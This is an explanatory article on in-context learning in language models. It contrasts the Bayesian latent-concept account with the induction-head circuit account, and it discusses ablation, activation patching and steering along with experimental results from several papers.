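# In-context learning as Bayesian inference and as induction-head circuits

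## In-context learning and the parts of a transformer that matter here

In-context learning is the improvement in a language model's predictions that comes from the content of its prompt, with the model's weights fixed. For example, a user can type a few English words with their French translations, add another English word, and get its translation back. Two explanations have shaped much of the research. The statistical explanation is that the prompt serves as evidence about what kind of text this is, and the model predicts accordingly. The mechanical explanation is that components inside the network, called induction heads, continue a pattern that has already occurred.

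Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used a prompt about the nationalities of famous people. A small variation on it suits both explanations:

> Marie Curie was Polish. Albert Einstein was German. Marie Curie was

On the Bayesian account, the opening sentences make it probable that the text comes from a source that pairs people with nationalities, and the model predicts "Polish" because that hidden source (the latent concept) would produce it. On the induction-head account, an attention head matches the final "Marie Curie was" to the same words at the start and raises the probability of the word that followed them there. If the first sentence were removed, "Polish" would not appear in the prompt, so the model could not produce it by literal copying. Much of the dispute concerns prompts of that kind.

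### Two meanings of in-context learning

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training on next-token prediction adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The loss at a position is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is about 0.7 when the probability is 1/2 and about 4.6 when it is 1/100.

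Researchers use "in-context learning" for two different measurements. The more familiar one is success on few-shot prompts, which give several input-output examples of a task and then a new input. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested this on GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters. They typically put 10 to 100 demonstrations in the prompt, as many as the model's window of 2,048 tokens would hold, and scored the answer to a new case. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a full few-shot prompt. In a footnote, Brown and colleagues said their terms took no position on whether the model uses the demonstrations to learn a new task from scratch or to recognise a pattern from training, and researchers still disagree about which it does.

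The other measurement is how loss falls with position in the text. Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), plotted the loss of each token against its place in a 1,024-token context and found that it fell as a power law. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), summarized the curve as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A more negative score means more improvement. By token 50, the language and type of text are usually clear. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary but report that other choices don't change their conclusions. They preferred this score because it doesn't require anyone to choose tasks, though it also doesn't isolate any particular ability.

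The founding papers of the two accounts study different things. Xie and colleagues set out to explain few-shot prompts, which look unlike ordinary training text. A biography, for example, doesn't normally alternate between names and nationalities. Olsson and colleagues measured how much loss falls later in a text, mostly using ordinary text. The two are related, since a model that works out the source of an ordinary document should also predict its later tokens better, and Olsson and colleagues also examined a couple of few-shot tasks. But a result on one measure doesn't necessarily hold for the other. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared 12 models and found that removing one group of heads hurt few-shot accuracy but had little effect on the loss score, while removing induction heads showed the opposite pattern. They recommend calling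 the loss score "token-loss difference" and keeping "in-context learning" for few-shot success.

Token-loss difference has its own weakness, because it measures how far the loss falls between early and late positions but not how low the loss is. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary 36-layer model with a "looped" one that runs some of its layers twice. The looped model's loss fell further, partly because it started higher, but it was still higher than the ordinary model's at the end of the text.

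Falling loss alone also doesn't favour either account. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that it is a predictable result of next-token training, especially when the data mix several sources and each sequence comes from only one, because a good predictor must then adapt to the sequence at hand. Any serious explanation has to produce this fall, so evidence that separates the two accounts has to come from finer detail in the predictions or from the components that make them.

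### Inside a transformer

The language models discussed here are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes their architecture in a form that suits the search for mechanisms. An embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector kept at each position in the text. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, an unembedding turns the vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. A component raises a token's probability by adding a vector to the residual stream that raises the token's logit.

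Each layer has a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and an attention part, which consists of several heads that work in parallel. GPT-2 small, which researchers often study because of its size, has 12 layers of 12 heads each. GPT-3 has 96 layers of 96 heads each.

An attention head moves information from one position to another. Write x_i for the residual stream at the current position i, and x_j for the stream at some position j no later than i. The head multiplies these vectors by weight matrices to get a query for the current position, and a key and a value for each position it can draw on:

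q_i = W_Q x_i,  k_j = W_K x_j,  v_j = W_V x_j

The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights A_ij that add up to one. With three positions and scores of 2, 0 and 0, for example, the weights come to about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The head then averages the values with these weights, multiplies by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at position i:

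output_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij v_j

Elhage and colleagues stress that an attention head performs two separable operations. The query and key matrices determine where the head attends (the QK circuit), and the value and output matrices determine what it writes once it attends there (the OV circuit). A head that copies needs a QK circuit that picks out the right earlier token and an OV circuit that raises the logit of whatever token the head attends to.

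An MLP layer transforms the vector at each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. It can combine information already at a position, but only attention can move information between positions. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers, which can predict the next token only from the present one, as when "Obama" follows "Barack". All in-context learning in a transformer therefore depends on attention heads, even if that learning is Bayesian inference. The two accounts disagree about what the heads compute and what the rest of the network does with the result.

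*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses "circuit" to mean a collection of components responsible for a particular behaviour, though not necessarily the smallest such collection. In its toy example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A previous-token head, which writes information about the preceding token into the current position, brings "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". An induction circuit also starts with a previous-token head, but its second component is another attention head. Real circuits are messier than the toy example, in large part because of MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues had much less success understanding MLP layers than attention layers, and did most of their analysis on models with one or two layers and no MLPs. The most complete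 descriptions of induction heads therefore come from networks too simple for practical use.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise a probability in the light of evidence. In words: the probability of a hypothesis after the evidence is proportional to its probability beforehand, times the probability that the hypothesis gave to the evidence. In the present subject the hypotheses are latent concepts, written θ, and the evidence is the prompt:

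p(θ | prompt) = p(prompt | θ) × p(θ) / p(prompt)

The prior, p(θ), is how probable the concept is before the prompt begins. The likelihood, p(prompt | θ), is how probable that concept makes this exact prompt. The posterior, p(θ | prompt), is how probable the concept is after the prompt is taken into account. The denominator is the same for every concept and only makes the posteriors add up to one.

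To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose that two concepts could generate sentences of the form "so-and-so was". The first always continues with a nationality and has a prior of 0.2. The second continues with many kinds of information and has a prior of 0.8. The prompt opens with "Albert Einstein was German". The nationality concept gives "German" a probability of 0.5, the miscellaneous concept gives it 0.05, and the rest of the sentence is equally likely under both. The products of prior and likelihood are 0.10 and 0.04, so the posterior of the nationality concept is 0.10/0.14, or 0.71. A second example with the same likelihoods raises it to 0.96.

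To predict the next token, a Bayesian reasoner averages the forecasts of all the concepts, each weighted by its posterior. The result is the posterior predictive:

p(next token | prompt) = Σ_θ p(next token | prompt, θ) × p(θ | prompt)

Suppose the prompt now ends with "Marie Curie was", and that "Polish" has a probability of 0.6 under the nationality concept and 0.02 under the miscellaneous concept. If the new name is equally likely under both concepts, the averaged probability of "Polish" is 0.14 with no examples, 0.43 after one and 0.58 after two, and the loss on that token drops from 2.0 with no examples to 0.55 after two. The examples contained no information about Curie, but they shifted weight towards a concept under which "Polish" was already likely. This pattern is called task recognition. The model identifies which source or task known from training produced the prompt, then uses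 what its weights store about it.

A network could output exactly these probabilities without representing a posterior over concepts internally. Agreement with the formula therefore doesn't show how the network produces its outputs. Researchers have to intervene on its computations to learn that.

### Ablation, activation patching and steering

Ablation removes a component's output to see what the model does worse without it. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation, which Yin and Steinhardt used, replaces it with the component's average output over a dataset. This is less likely to put the rest of the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. If accuracy on a set of prompts collapses without a head, the model was relying on that head for those prompts, but the collapse does not show what the head computed.

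A small effect is harder to interpret, because later components often partly compensate for the ablated one. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that this self-repair can lead researchers to underestimate a component and misattribute its role. The standard example uses sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which GPT-2 small relies on certain heads to complete with "Mary". When researchers ablate these heads, backup heads that had contributed little take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that the backups restore about 70% of the lost effect, so ablation would show only roughly a third of the original heads' true effect.

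Ablating heads one at a time can miss the backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone in the intact model barely distinguished the eight known backups from the other heads, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by how much their importance grew once the main heads were ablated scored 0.94. Single ablations are therefore not enough to show that a head doesn't matter for in-context learning.

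Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter copies some activations from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run and compares the logits of "Rome" and "Paris". If the output shifts towards "Paris", the copied activations carried information about the landmark. Ablation would disturb everything those activations encode, including what the prompts share, such as being English sentences about a building's location, while patching changes only what differs between them.

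Copying activations from a normal run into a run on a corrupted prompt tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour needs them. If a behaviour requires two heads together, restoring only one does not bring it back, but corrupting either one breaks it. If either head is enough on its own, corrupting just one has no effect on the behaviour. Patching results also apply only to the kinds of prompts tested, and they depend on the method used. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda found that different ways of corrupting the prompt and scoring the output could lead to different conclusions about the same model.

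Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Experimenters usually obtain the vector by contrasting activations from two sets of prompts, such as formal and informal ones. If the output then becomes more formal, adding the vector is enough to change the behaviour, but this doesn't show that the model uses that direction without steering. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across five traits and two model families, adding a perpendicular component to a steering vector made no detectable difference to behaviour. Many vectors can therefore have the same effect, so success with one doesn't identify it as the one the model uses.

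Failed steering also doesn't prove that a model lacks a concept, because the model may well represent the concept in a form that no single fixed vector can capture. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering works best when the contrasts from individual training examples all point in roughly the same direction. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that success also correlates with how cleanly the two sets of activations separate.

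## The Bayesian account: the prompt as evidence about a hidden concept

Most documents keep to one subject and one format, as a page of short biographies does. Xie and colleagues based the Bayesian account on this coherence. Training on ordinary documents favours models that infer the concept behind the text, and on their account a model applies the same inference to a few-shot prompt, which is an unusual kind of text. They formalised the argument using a model of text simple enough for proofs, then tested it on artificial data.

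### Documents with a hidden concept

In a Markov chain, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. In a hidden Markov model, each state emits a token, and the reader sees only the tokens. For a biography, the states could be "name", "nationality" and "occupation", and the tokens "Albert Einstein", "German" and "physicist". A table of transition probabilities determines how likely each state is to follow another.

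Xie and colleagues identify the latent concept θ with that table. A document begins with a random draw of one concept from the prior p(θ), and the concept stays fixed while the chain runs and emits the document's tokens. One concept might usually move from name to nationality to occupation, and another from name to birthplace to date. Since the training documents come from many concepts, the probability of any document is an average over them:

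p(o_1, …, o_T) = ∫ p(o_1, …, o_T | θ) p(θ) dθ

The integral replaces a sum when the concepts form a continuous range. Xie and colleagues assume that the model has enough data and capacity to fit its training distribution exactly. Its prediction of an answer is then the posterior predictive, which is the same kind of integral weighted by the posterior instead of the prior. This is because average next-token loss is lowest when a model outputs the true conditional probabilities, and for documents from a mixture of concepts, these are the posterior-weighted averages. The result requires no further assumption about the network, such as built-in concept inference or training on few-shot prompts.

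### Two coins

Suppose someone picks one of two coins, each representing a concept, and tosses it repeatedly. One coin lands heads with probability 0.8 and has a prior of 0.1. The other lands heads with probability 0.3 and has a prior of 0.9. The first three tosses all come up heads.

| Heads so far | Posterior of the 0.8 coin | Forecast of heads on the next toss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
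| 1 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

For the last row, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.1 × 0.8³ = 0.0512 and 0.9 × 0.3³ = 0.0243. The posterior of the 0.8 coin is therefore 0.0512/0.0755, or about 0.68, and the forecast is 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.3, or about 0.64. The tosses only shift weight from one coin to the other, so the forecast cannot rise above 0.8 however many heads come up.

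Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by 0.8/0.3, or 2.67, and each tail multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. If the 0.8 coin is in use, the natural logarithm of the odds rises by an average of 0.53 per toss. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the coins, which measures how fast data from one source count as evidence against another. The 0.8 coin started at odds of one to nine, and after 16 heads and 4 tails its odds are about 4,800 to one.

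### Why a few-shot prompt is a hard case

A few-shot prompt joins separate examples end to end. If it were an ordinary document, the posterior would settle on the right concept much as it does with the coins. In the theory, each example has k tokens, the last of which is the answer, and a delimiter such as a line break separates it from the next. The tokens follow the concept's usual transitions within an example but not between examples. In a biography, an occupation tends to follow "German", but in the prompt the next words are "Mahatma Gandhi". The whole prompt is therefore improbable under every concept, including the right one. Standard theorems about posteriors usually assume independent observations from the model's own distribution, so Xie and colleagues needed a new proof.

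Their proof compares each rival concept θ with the concept behind the prompt, θ*. For a prompt with n examples, it uses the average log ratio of their likelihoods:

r_n(θ) = (1/n) log [ p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*) ]

In the posterior predictive, each rival's prior gets multiplied by exp(n · r_n(θ)), while for θ* this factor is always 1. If r_n(θ) settles at a negative value, the rival's share shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. The distinguishability condition ensures that this happens for every rival:

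KL_1 + KL_2 + … + KL_k > ε_start + ε_delim

KL_j is the divergence between the prompt concept's and the rival concept's predictions for the j-th token of an example. ε_start and ε_delim are upper limits on how much misleading evidence the unnatural joins can add, the first from the abrupt start of each example and the second from the delimiter. Both sides are measured per example because each new example adds another join.

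With the coins, suppose that a separator follows each example and can, at worst, halve the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin, a loss of 0.69 in log odds. If each example is a single toss, it contributes only 0.53 on average, so the condition fails. Adding more one-toss examples doesn't help, since each brings its own separator, but lengthening them can. With two tosses per example, the average signal is 1.07 and the condition holds.

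When the condition holds, the theorem guarantees that as n grows without limit, the model's most probable answer becomes the most probable answer under the prompt concept, and its error rate becomes the lowest that any predictor could achieve. The guarantee also assumes that the prompt concept belongs to the family that generated the training data, that the delimiter does not point strongly towards one concept, that examples begin roughly as text after a delimiter would, and that the prompt concept does not rule out any transition entirely. Because the theorem describes only the limit, it does not establish how many examples are enough.

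Some rival concepts may be too similar to the prompt concept to satisfy the condition, but they also make similar predictions, so confusing them with the prompt concept causes less error. Under extra conditions, Xie and colleagues prove that the upper bound on the excess error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k.

On this theory, every token of an example is evidence, including the tokens of the input. Xie and colleagues tested the effect of example length on GPT-3 using LAMBADA, a passage-completion task. Five examples of 500–600 characters gave 70.7% accuracy on short test passages, against 69.8% for five examples of 200–300 characters, even though the shorter examples matched the test passages better. The difference is small, and ten short examples beat both, at 71.4%. A Stanford AI Lab post on the theory uses the evidence from input tokens to explain why models often tolerate random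 labels in a prompt.

### The GINC experiments

To test the theory with real networks, Xie and colleagues generated an artificial dataset called GINC (Generative In-Context learning dataset). Each hidden state combines one of ten entities, such as a person, with one of ten properties, such as a nationality. A fixed table maps each combination to a token. The entity stays the same from one token to the next with a probability of at least 0.9, while the property changes quickly. A concept is a set of transition probabilities between properties. Each of the 1,000 training documents is about 10,000 tokens long and uses only one of five concepts.

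The test prompts contained 0 to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens each. All examples in a prompt shared a concept and a starting property but had varying entities. The correct answer was the most probable token under the prompt concept, which avoided the error that random sampling would have added.

The experiment compared transformers of three sizes with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries information forward in a memory of fixed size. It has no attention heads. Accuracy rose with the number and length of examples in both kinds of network. With 64 examples of ten tokens, the averages over five training runs were:

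| Network | Parameters | 50-token vocabulary | 100-token vocabulary | 150-token vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 60.2% | 67.4% | 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 81.2% | 84.6% | 98.4% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 84.7% | 88.7% | 98.1% |
| LSTM | 28 million | 95.8% | 95.8% | 99.2% |

A larger vocabulary makes the task easier because fewer hidden states share a token, so each token gives more information about the state that emitted it.

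The LSTM results favour an account that does not depend on architecture. LSTMs have no attention and so cannot contain induction heads, yet they learned from the prompts and did better than every transformer in the test. Both kinds of network had the same training data and objective, and the Bayesian account explains in-context learning from these alone. Xie and colleagues suggest that the LSTMs may have done so well because their step-by-step updating resembles a hidden Markov model. However, the result is limited to GINC, and the transformers could still have used induction heads to reach similar answers.

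Further tests changed the training data for a four-layer transformer. When all documents came from a single concept, accuracy no longer rose with the number of examples. It also failed to rise after training on random transitions, which exposed the model to every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. The data therefore needed not just variety but several concepts, each of which held for a whole document.

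In-context learning also failed when the prompts came from five new concepts absent from training, which agrees with the theory's assumption that the prompt concept belongs to the training family. This failure makes GINC a clear case of task recognition, but large models appear to do more than that. The Stanford AI Lab post describes a task with an arbitrary mapping, such as sports to animals and vegetables to sports, which GPT-3 learned almost perfectly from examples. The post suggests that a concept may consist of several variables, including general operations such as swapping or copying, which a model could combine in new ways, but it acknowledges that this idea needs more work. Until someone specifies which combinations count as known concepts, almost any success on a new task could fit the account.

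The order of the examples also mattered. Xie and colleagues put each of ten sets of four examples into all 24 possible orders, and accuracy differed by 10 to 40 percentage points between orders of the same set. Other researchers had already seen this effect in GPT-3. An ideal Bayesian predictor could show some of this variation, because the hidden Markov chain continues across delimiters, which makes an example's probability depend on what precedes it. But the experiment measured only the transformer's accuracy, so we can't tell how much of the variation an ideal predictor would share. It also used the four-layer model, and the LSTM's scores suggest that this model was far from ideal on this data.

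The GINC results also raise a problem for the assumption that the model fits its training distribution exactly. With the 50-token vocabulary, the 12-layer and 16-layer transformers had the same loss on held-out documents, 1.33, but scored 81% and 85% on prompts. The LSTM had a slightly worse loss, 1.35, but scored 96%. So a model's average fit to its training distribution does not determine how well it handles prompts, possibly because sequences like few-shot prompts are so improbable under that distribution that errors on them barely affect the average loss. Xie and colleagues leave the effects of size and architecture as open questions.

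### Bayesian model averaging

In *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) replace the hidden Markov model with almost any process in which a hidden concept governs how answers depend on inputs. One of their examples is the prompt "Cats are animals, pineapples are plants, mushrooms are", where the concept is biological classification and the answer is "fungi". They prove that a perfectly trained model performs Bayesian model averaging, which means it averages forecasts by posterior weight. The proof does not depend on the network's structure, which they say partly explains the LSTM results.

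They also measure performance in a way that works with any number of examples. Regret is the extra loss per example compared with the single concept that, in hindsight, predicted the answers best. The averaged forecast gives a sequence of answers at least as much probability as any one concept gives it, multiplied by that concept's prior. In logarithms, its total loss can exceed the loss under concept θ by no more than log(1/p(θ)). After t examples, this gives

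regret ≤ log(1/p(θ*)) / t

where θ* is the concept that predicted best. With the coins, the 0.8 coin gives three heads a probability of 0.512 and the averaged forecast gives them 0.0755. The difference in log loss is 1.9, within the limit of log 10, or 2.3. If a model had to choose among 1,000 equally probable concepts, the limit would be 6.9 in total, or 0.14 per example over 50 examples. This result doesn't require the concepts to be distinguishable, since a forecaster that can't tell two concepts apart loses little by averaging them.

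Zhang and colleagues then ask how attention could perform the averaging. They take a special case in which the concept is a linear map from keys to values, with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, and construct a variant of attention that computes the Bayesian average exactly. They prove that, in the same case, ordinary softmax attention approaches the same output, up to a constant factor, as the number of independent examples goes to infinity. The proof doesn't establish that training a language model produces attention heads that approximate this average.

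Zhang and colleagues criticise Xie and colleagues for assuming access to the true distribution of language, which hides how training affects in-context learning. Zhang and colleagues' bound for an imperfect model adds a term for the error left over from training. They show that this error falls with more training data and, under certain smoothness conditions, with a deeper model. But the bound multiplies the error by a factor κ, which must be at least as large as the ratio of a prompt's frequency in use to its frequency in training. Few-shot prompts, which the theory is meant to explain, can make κ very large when they do not resemble ordinary text, and the bound then guarantees very little about them.

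### Trained transformers beside the exact Bayesian predictor

Researchers can test how close real networks come to the ideal when they know the prior and can compute the exact answer. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained one two-layer transformer on coins with a heads probability of either 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with any probability between 0 and 1. Both followed the exact Bayesian forecasts at every bias and sequence length tested. On the same sequences from 0.2 and 0.8 coins, the total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower for the model trained only on those two biases. The corresponding difference between the two exact Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits.

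Good forecasts alone are weak evidence for the Bayesian account, since several methods can do well on easy data. Feder and Urbanke therefore also tested conditions in which the Bayesian predictor should fail. They trained transformers on sequences in which each token stood for a pair of symbols from two independent chains, then scrambled the token labels at test time. A Bayesian predictor that still assumes two independent chains cannot fully recover, however long the sequence. In one setting, after 1,024 tokens, its loss was 2.299 bits per token higher than that of a predictor given the true source, and the transformer's loss was 2.309 bits higher. Such a close match in error is stronger evidence for the Bayesian account than good forecasts are.

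Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, made similar comparisons across many mathematical tasks. They trained transformers from scratch on sequences of inputs and outputs (x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2), ...), with a new function f for each sequence, to predict f(x) for the last input. The training loss was squared error, for which the ideal prediction is the posterior mean, the average of f(x) over all functions with each function weighted by its posterior probability.

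In Panwar and colleagues' clearest test, f was a weighted sum of ten input numbers. The first weight was equally likely to be 3 or −3, and the other nine came from a standard Gaussian. An ideal predictor has to work out which of these two groups the function belongs to and estimate the remaining weights. The transformer's errors almost exactly matched those of this ideal predictor, the posterior mean, at every prompt length. The researchers also queried the model on extra inputs and solved for the weights its answers implied, which also nearly matched the ideal predictor's. They conclude that a model doesn't need to recognise the task before solving it, because the Bayesian formula does both at once by averaging over the groups.

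Another experiment found that a model's preference for certain frequencies depended on its training data, as a prior learned from the data should. The functions were sums of waves of different frequencies. When all frequencies were equally common in training, the model showed no preference among them. When the training data combined groups of functions with different maximum frequencies, low frequencies appeared in more of the functions, and the model favoured them after only a few examples. Training data weighted towards high frequencies produced the opposite preference.

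#### Where the models departed from Bayes

Panwar and colleagues also found cases where transformers departed from Bayesian prediction. In one, they trained transformers on functions built from products of pairs of inputs, including squares. Each training group contained ten of the 55 possible products, and the number of groups ranged from 10 to 5,000. A Bayesian predictor with the training distribution as its prior would assign probability only to the groups used in training. Transformers trained on few groups did badly on unseen groups, as this predictor would. Those trained on many groups did about as well on unseen groups as on familiar ones, but did worse on the familiar ones than transformers trained on fewer groups.

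They examined this more closely in linear regression with noisy outputs, where each task was a list of eight weights and the number of training tasks ran from 2 to about a million. On tasks absent from training, models trained on up to 64 tasks behaved like a Bayesian predictor whose prior contained only the training tasks. Models trained on 4,096 or more behaved like ridge regression, which is the Bayesian predictor for weights drawn from the whole Gaussian distribution. Between 128 and 2,048 tasks, the finished models matched neither predictor. These models had matched ridge regression earlier in training, but later moved towards the predictor for the training tasks alone. Panwar and colleagues call this "forgetting".

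How much these results count against the Bayesian account depends on the choice of prior. The models with many training tasks still made Bayesian predictions, but with a broader prior than the one in their training data. But if researchers can choose the prior after seeing the predictions, the account becomes very hard to refute. Feder and Urbanke avoid this problem by fixing the prior and computing the expected results from it alone.

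Transformers can also depart from ideal Bayesian prediction because their capacity is limited. In one of Feder and Urbanke's tests, the code that assigned labels to pairs of symbols changed with every sequence, so the model had to infer it each time. After 1,024 tokens, two-layer transformers lost about 0.14 bits per token more than a predictor that was given the source. This excess loss was 0.038 for the ideal predictor and 0.124 for one that did not use the pair structure. Eight-layer models with more training reached 0.040. Panwar and colleagues discuss earlier findings that transformers with only one or a few layers behave as if they were running gradient descent, which improves an estimate in small steps. They hypothesize that this may be the best approximation to Bayesian inference that such small networks can achieve.

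### The assumption of an exact fit

The main objection to Xie and colleagues' theory is that it assumes a model that fits its training distribution exactly. Given that assumption, the posterior-weighted average follows from the rules of probability. The theorem describes what an ideal predictor would output for an unusual prompt, but not how closely a trained network approximates that output or how the network computes it.

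Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, address the distance from the ideal. For squared error, they split a model's average error into two parts:

total error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap is the distance between the trained model and the ideal predictor. An exact fit is the special case in which this gap is zero. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains even for the ideal predictor, because the prompt contains a limited number of examples. Better training can reduce the gap but not the variance. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the gap shrinks as the number and length of training prompts grow, and that it widens when the inputs at test time differ from those in training.

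Their bound on the gap covers only transformers with uniform attention, which gives every example in the prompt the same weight. Such a network cannot pick out an earlier match for the current token, which is the defining operation of an induction head, so the proof does not cover induction heads. Equal weights suit their setting, in which the examples are independent and their order carries no information. Panwar and colleagues found that order made no difference to the transformer in one of their regression tasks, but language models are often sensitive to it. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024) observed in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* that studies of this kind rested on synthetic data or pure theory, though researchers have since tested large language models for Bayesian coherence.

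A small gap would still not show how the model computes its predictions. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) separates these questions. It uses the Bayesian view to define the training target and treats the transformer as an algorithm to study how the model learns that target.

Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, tested whether representing the concept helps in practice. They compared ordinary transformers with modified ones that had to compress the examples into a short summary before processing the new input. This constraint was meant to force the network to infer the hidden variable behind the task, such as the weights in a regression. Across regression, classification and reasoning tasks, both designs performed about equally well on familiar data,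 and the modified design generalised no better to unfamiliar data. It often extracted the right variable but did not use it effectively.

Mittal and colleagues also describe an alternative to inferring the variable, in which the model compares the new input directly with the earlier ones and weights their answers by similarity. Attention makes this easy, and Mittal and colleagues regard it as closely related to what induction heads do.

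## The induction-head account: match an earlier token and copy what followed

An induction head makes the simplest form of this direct comparison by looking for an earlier token identical to the current one. Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads in transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs, whose entire computation the researchers could trace through the weights.

### The circuit on "A B … A"

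Suppose token A comes just before token B in a text, and A later appears again. In the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, for example, A could be "Mrs" and B "Dursley", if we treat the surname as one token. The circuit takes three steps to raise the probability of B after the second A.

First, a previous-token head in layer 1 attends from B to the token just before it and adds information about A to the residual stream at B. It writes this information in different directions from those that hold B's own embedding, so layer 2 can read the two separately. If e is a token's embedding and P is the matrix that the head applies to it, the stream at B becomes

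x_B = e_B + P e_A

Next, the induction head in layer 2 compares a query from the second A with a key from each earlier position. At B, the score is

score = (W_Q e_A) · (W_K P e_A) + (W_Q e_A) · (W_K e_B)

Training shapes the matrices so that the first term is large when the current token matches the token before the attended position, while the second term contributes little. The head therefore attends to B because of what preceded it, almost regardless of what B is. If B has a score of 5 and 20 other positions each have a score of 0, softmax gives B about 88% of the attention.

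Finally, the head's OV circuit reads B's own embedding and raises B's logit. Matching and copying use separate matrices, so the circuit works for almost any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

The circuit needs two layers because an attention score depends only on the residual streams at the two positions it connects. At the input to layer 1, the stream at B contains nothing about the token before it, so the layer-1 score from the second A to B would be the same whatever token preceded B. An earlier layer therefore has to copy information about A to B's position.

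An induction head often needs to match more than one token. In the prompt about Marie Curie, "was" comes before both "Polish" and "German", so a head that matches only "was" divides its attention between them. To favour "Polish", it has to match "Curie was". Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported evidence of such longer matches in a replication published alongside the paper by Olsson and colleagues. His team replaced the attention scores of heads in two-layer models with idealised patterns and measured how much of each head's contribution to the loss remained. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token preserved 99%. For the induction head, a pattern based on exact single-token matches preserved about 65%, and adding two-token matches preserved another 10%. About a quarter of the induction head's contribution therefore depended on something else, even in these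 very small models.

Some models produce the same behaviour with a different circuit. Olsson and colleagues found signs of a "pointer-arithmetic" version in GPT-2. An earlier head attends from the second A to the first A and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. The extra information enters through the induction head's query instead of its key.

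Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour, partly because weights are hard to interpret in models with MLPs. They show the model a random sequence of tokens twice. A head qualifies if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). Because the tokens are random, the head can't rely on which words usually go together. Heads show both properties to varying degrees, but some score far above chance.

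### Timing, architecture and ablation

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, or circuits with a similar mechanism, might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. They measured in-context learning as the fall in loss from the 50th token to the 500th. They studied 34 transformers, ranging from one layer to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, with one training run each. They gave six arguments and graded each one. The grades below are for the claim that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning, and a dash means they gave no grade.

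| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| 2. Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| 3. Ablating the heads removes in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | – |
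| 4. The heads also perform abstract tasks | – | – | Plausibility |
| 5. The mechanism explains the improvement | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| 6. Large models resemble small ones | – | – | Analogy |
| Overall | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They are more confident of the weaker claim that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning. They grade the evidence for it "strong, causal" for both kinds of small model and "medium" for large ones.

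The first argument is that induction heads formed when in-context learning improved. In models with at least two layers, both happened between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and the improvement was abrupt. The loss at token 500 went from less than 0.15 below the loss at token 50 to about 0.4 below it, which corresponds to giving the correct token about 1.5 times the probability. This gap then stayed roughly constant for the rest of training. The overall loss curve also had a visible bump in the period when induction heads formed. One-layer models formed no induction heads and showed no bump, and their in-context learning never improved much.

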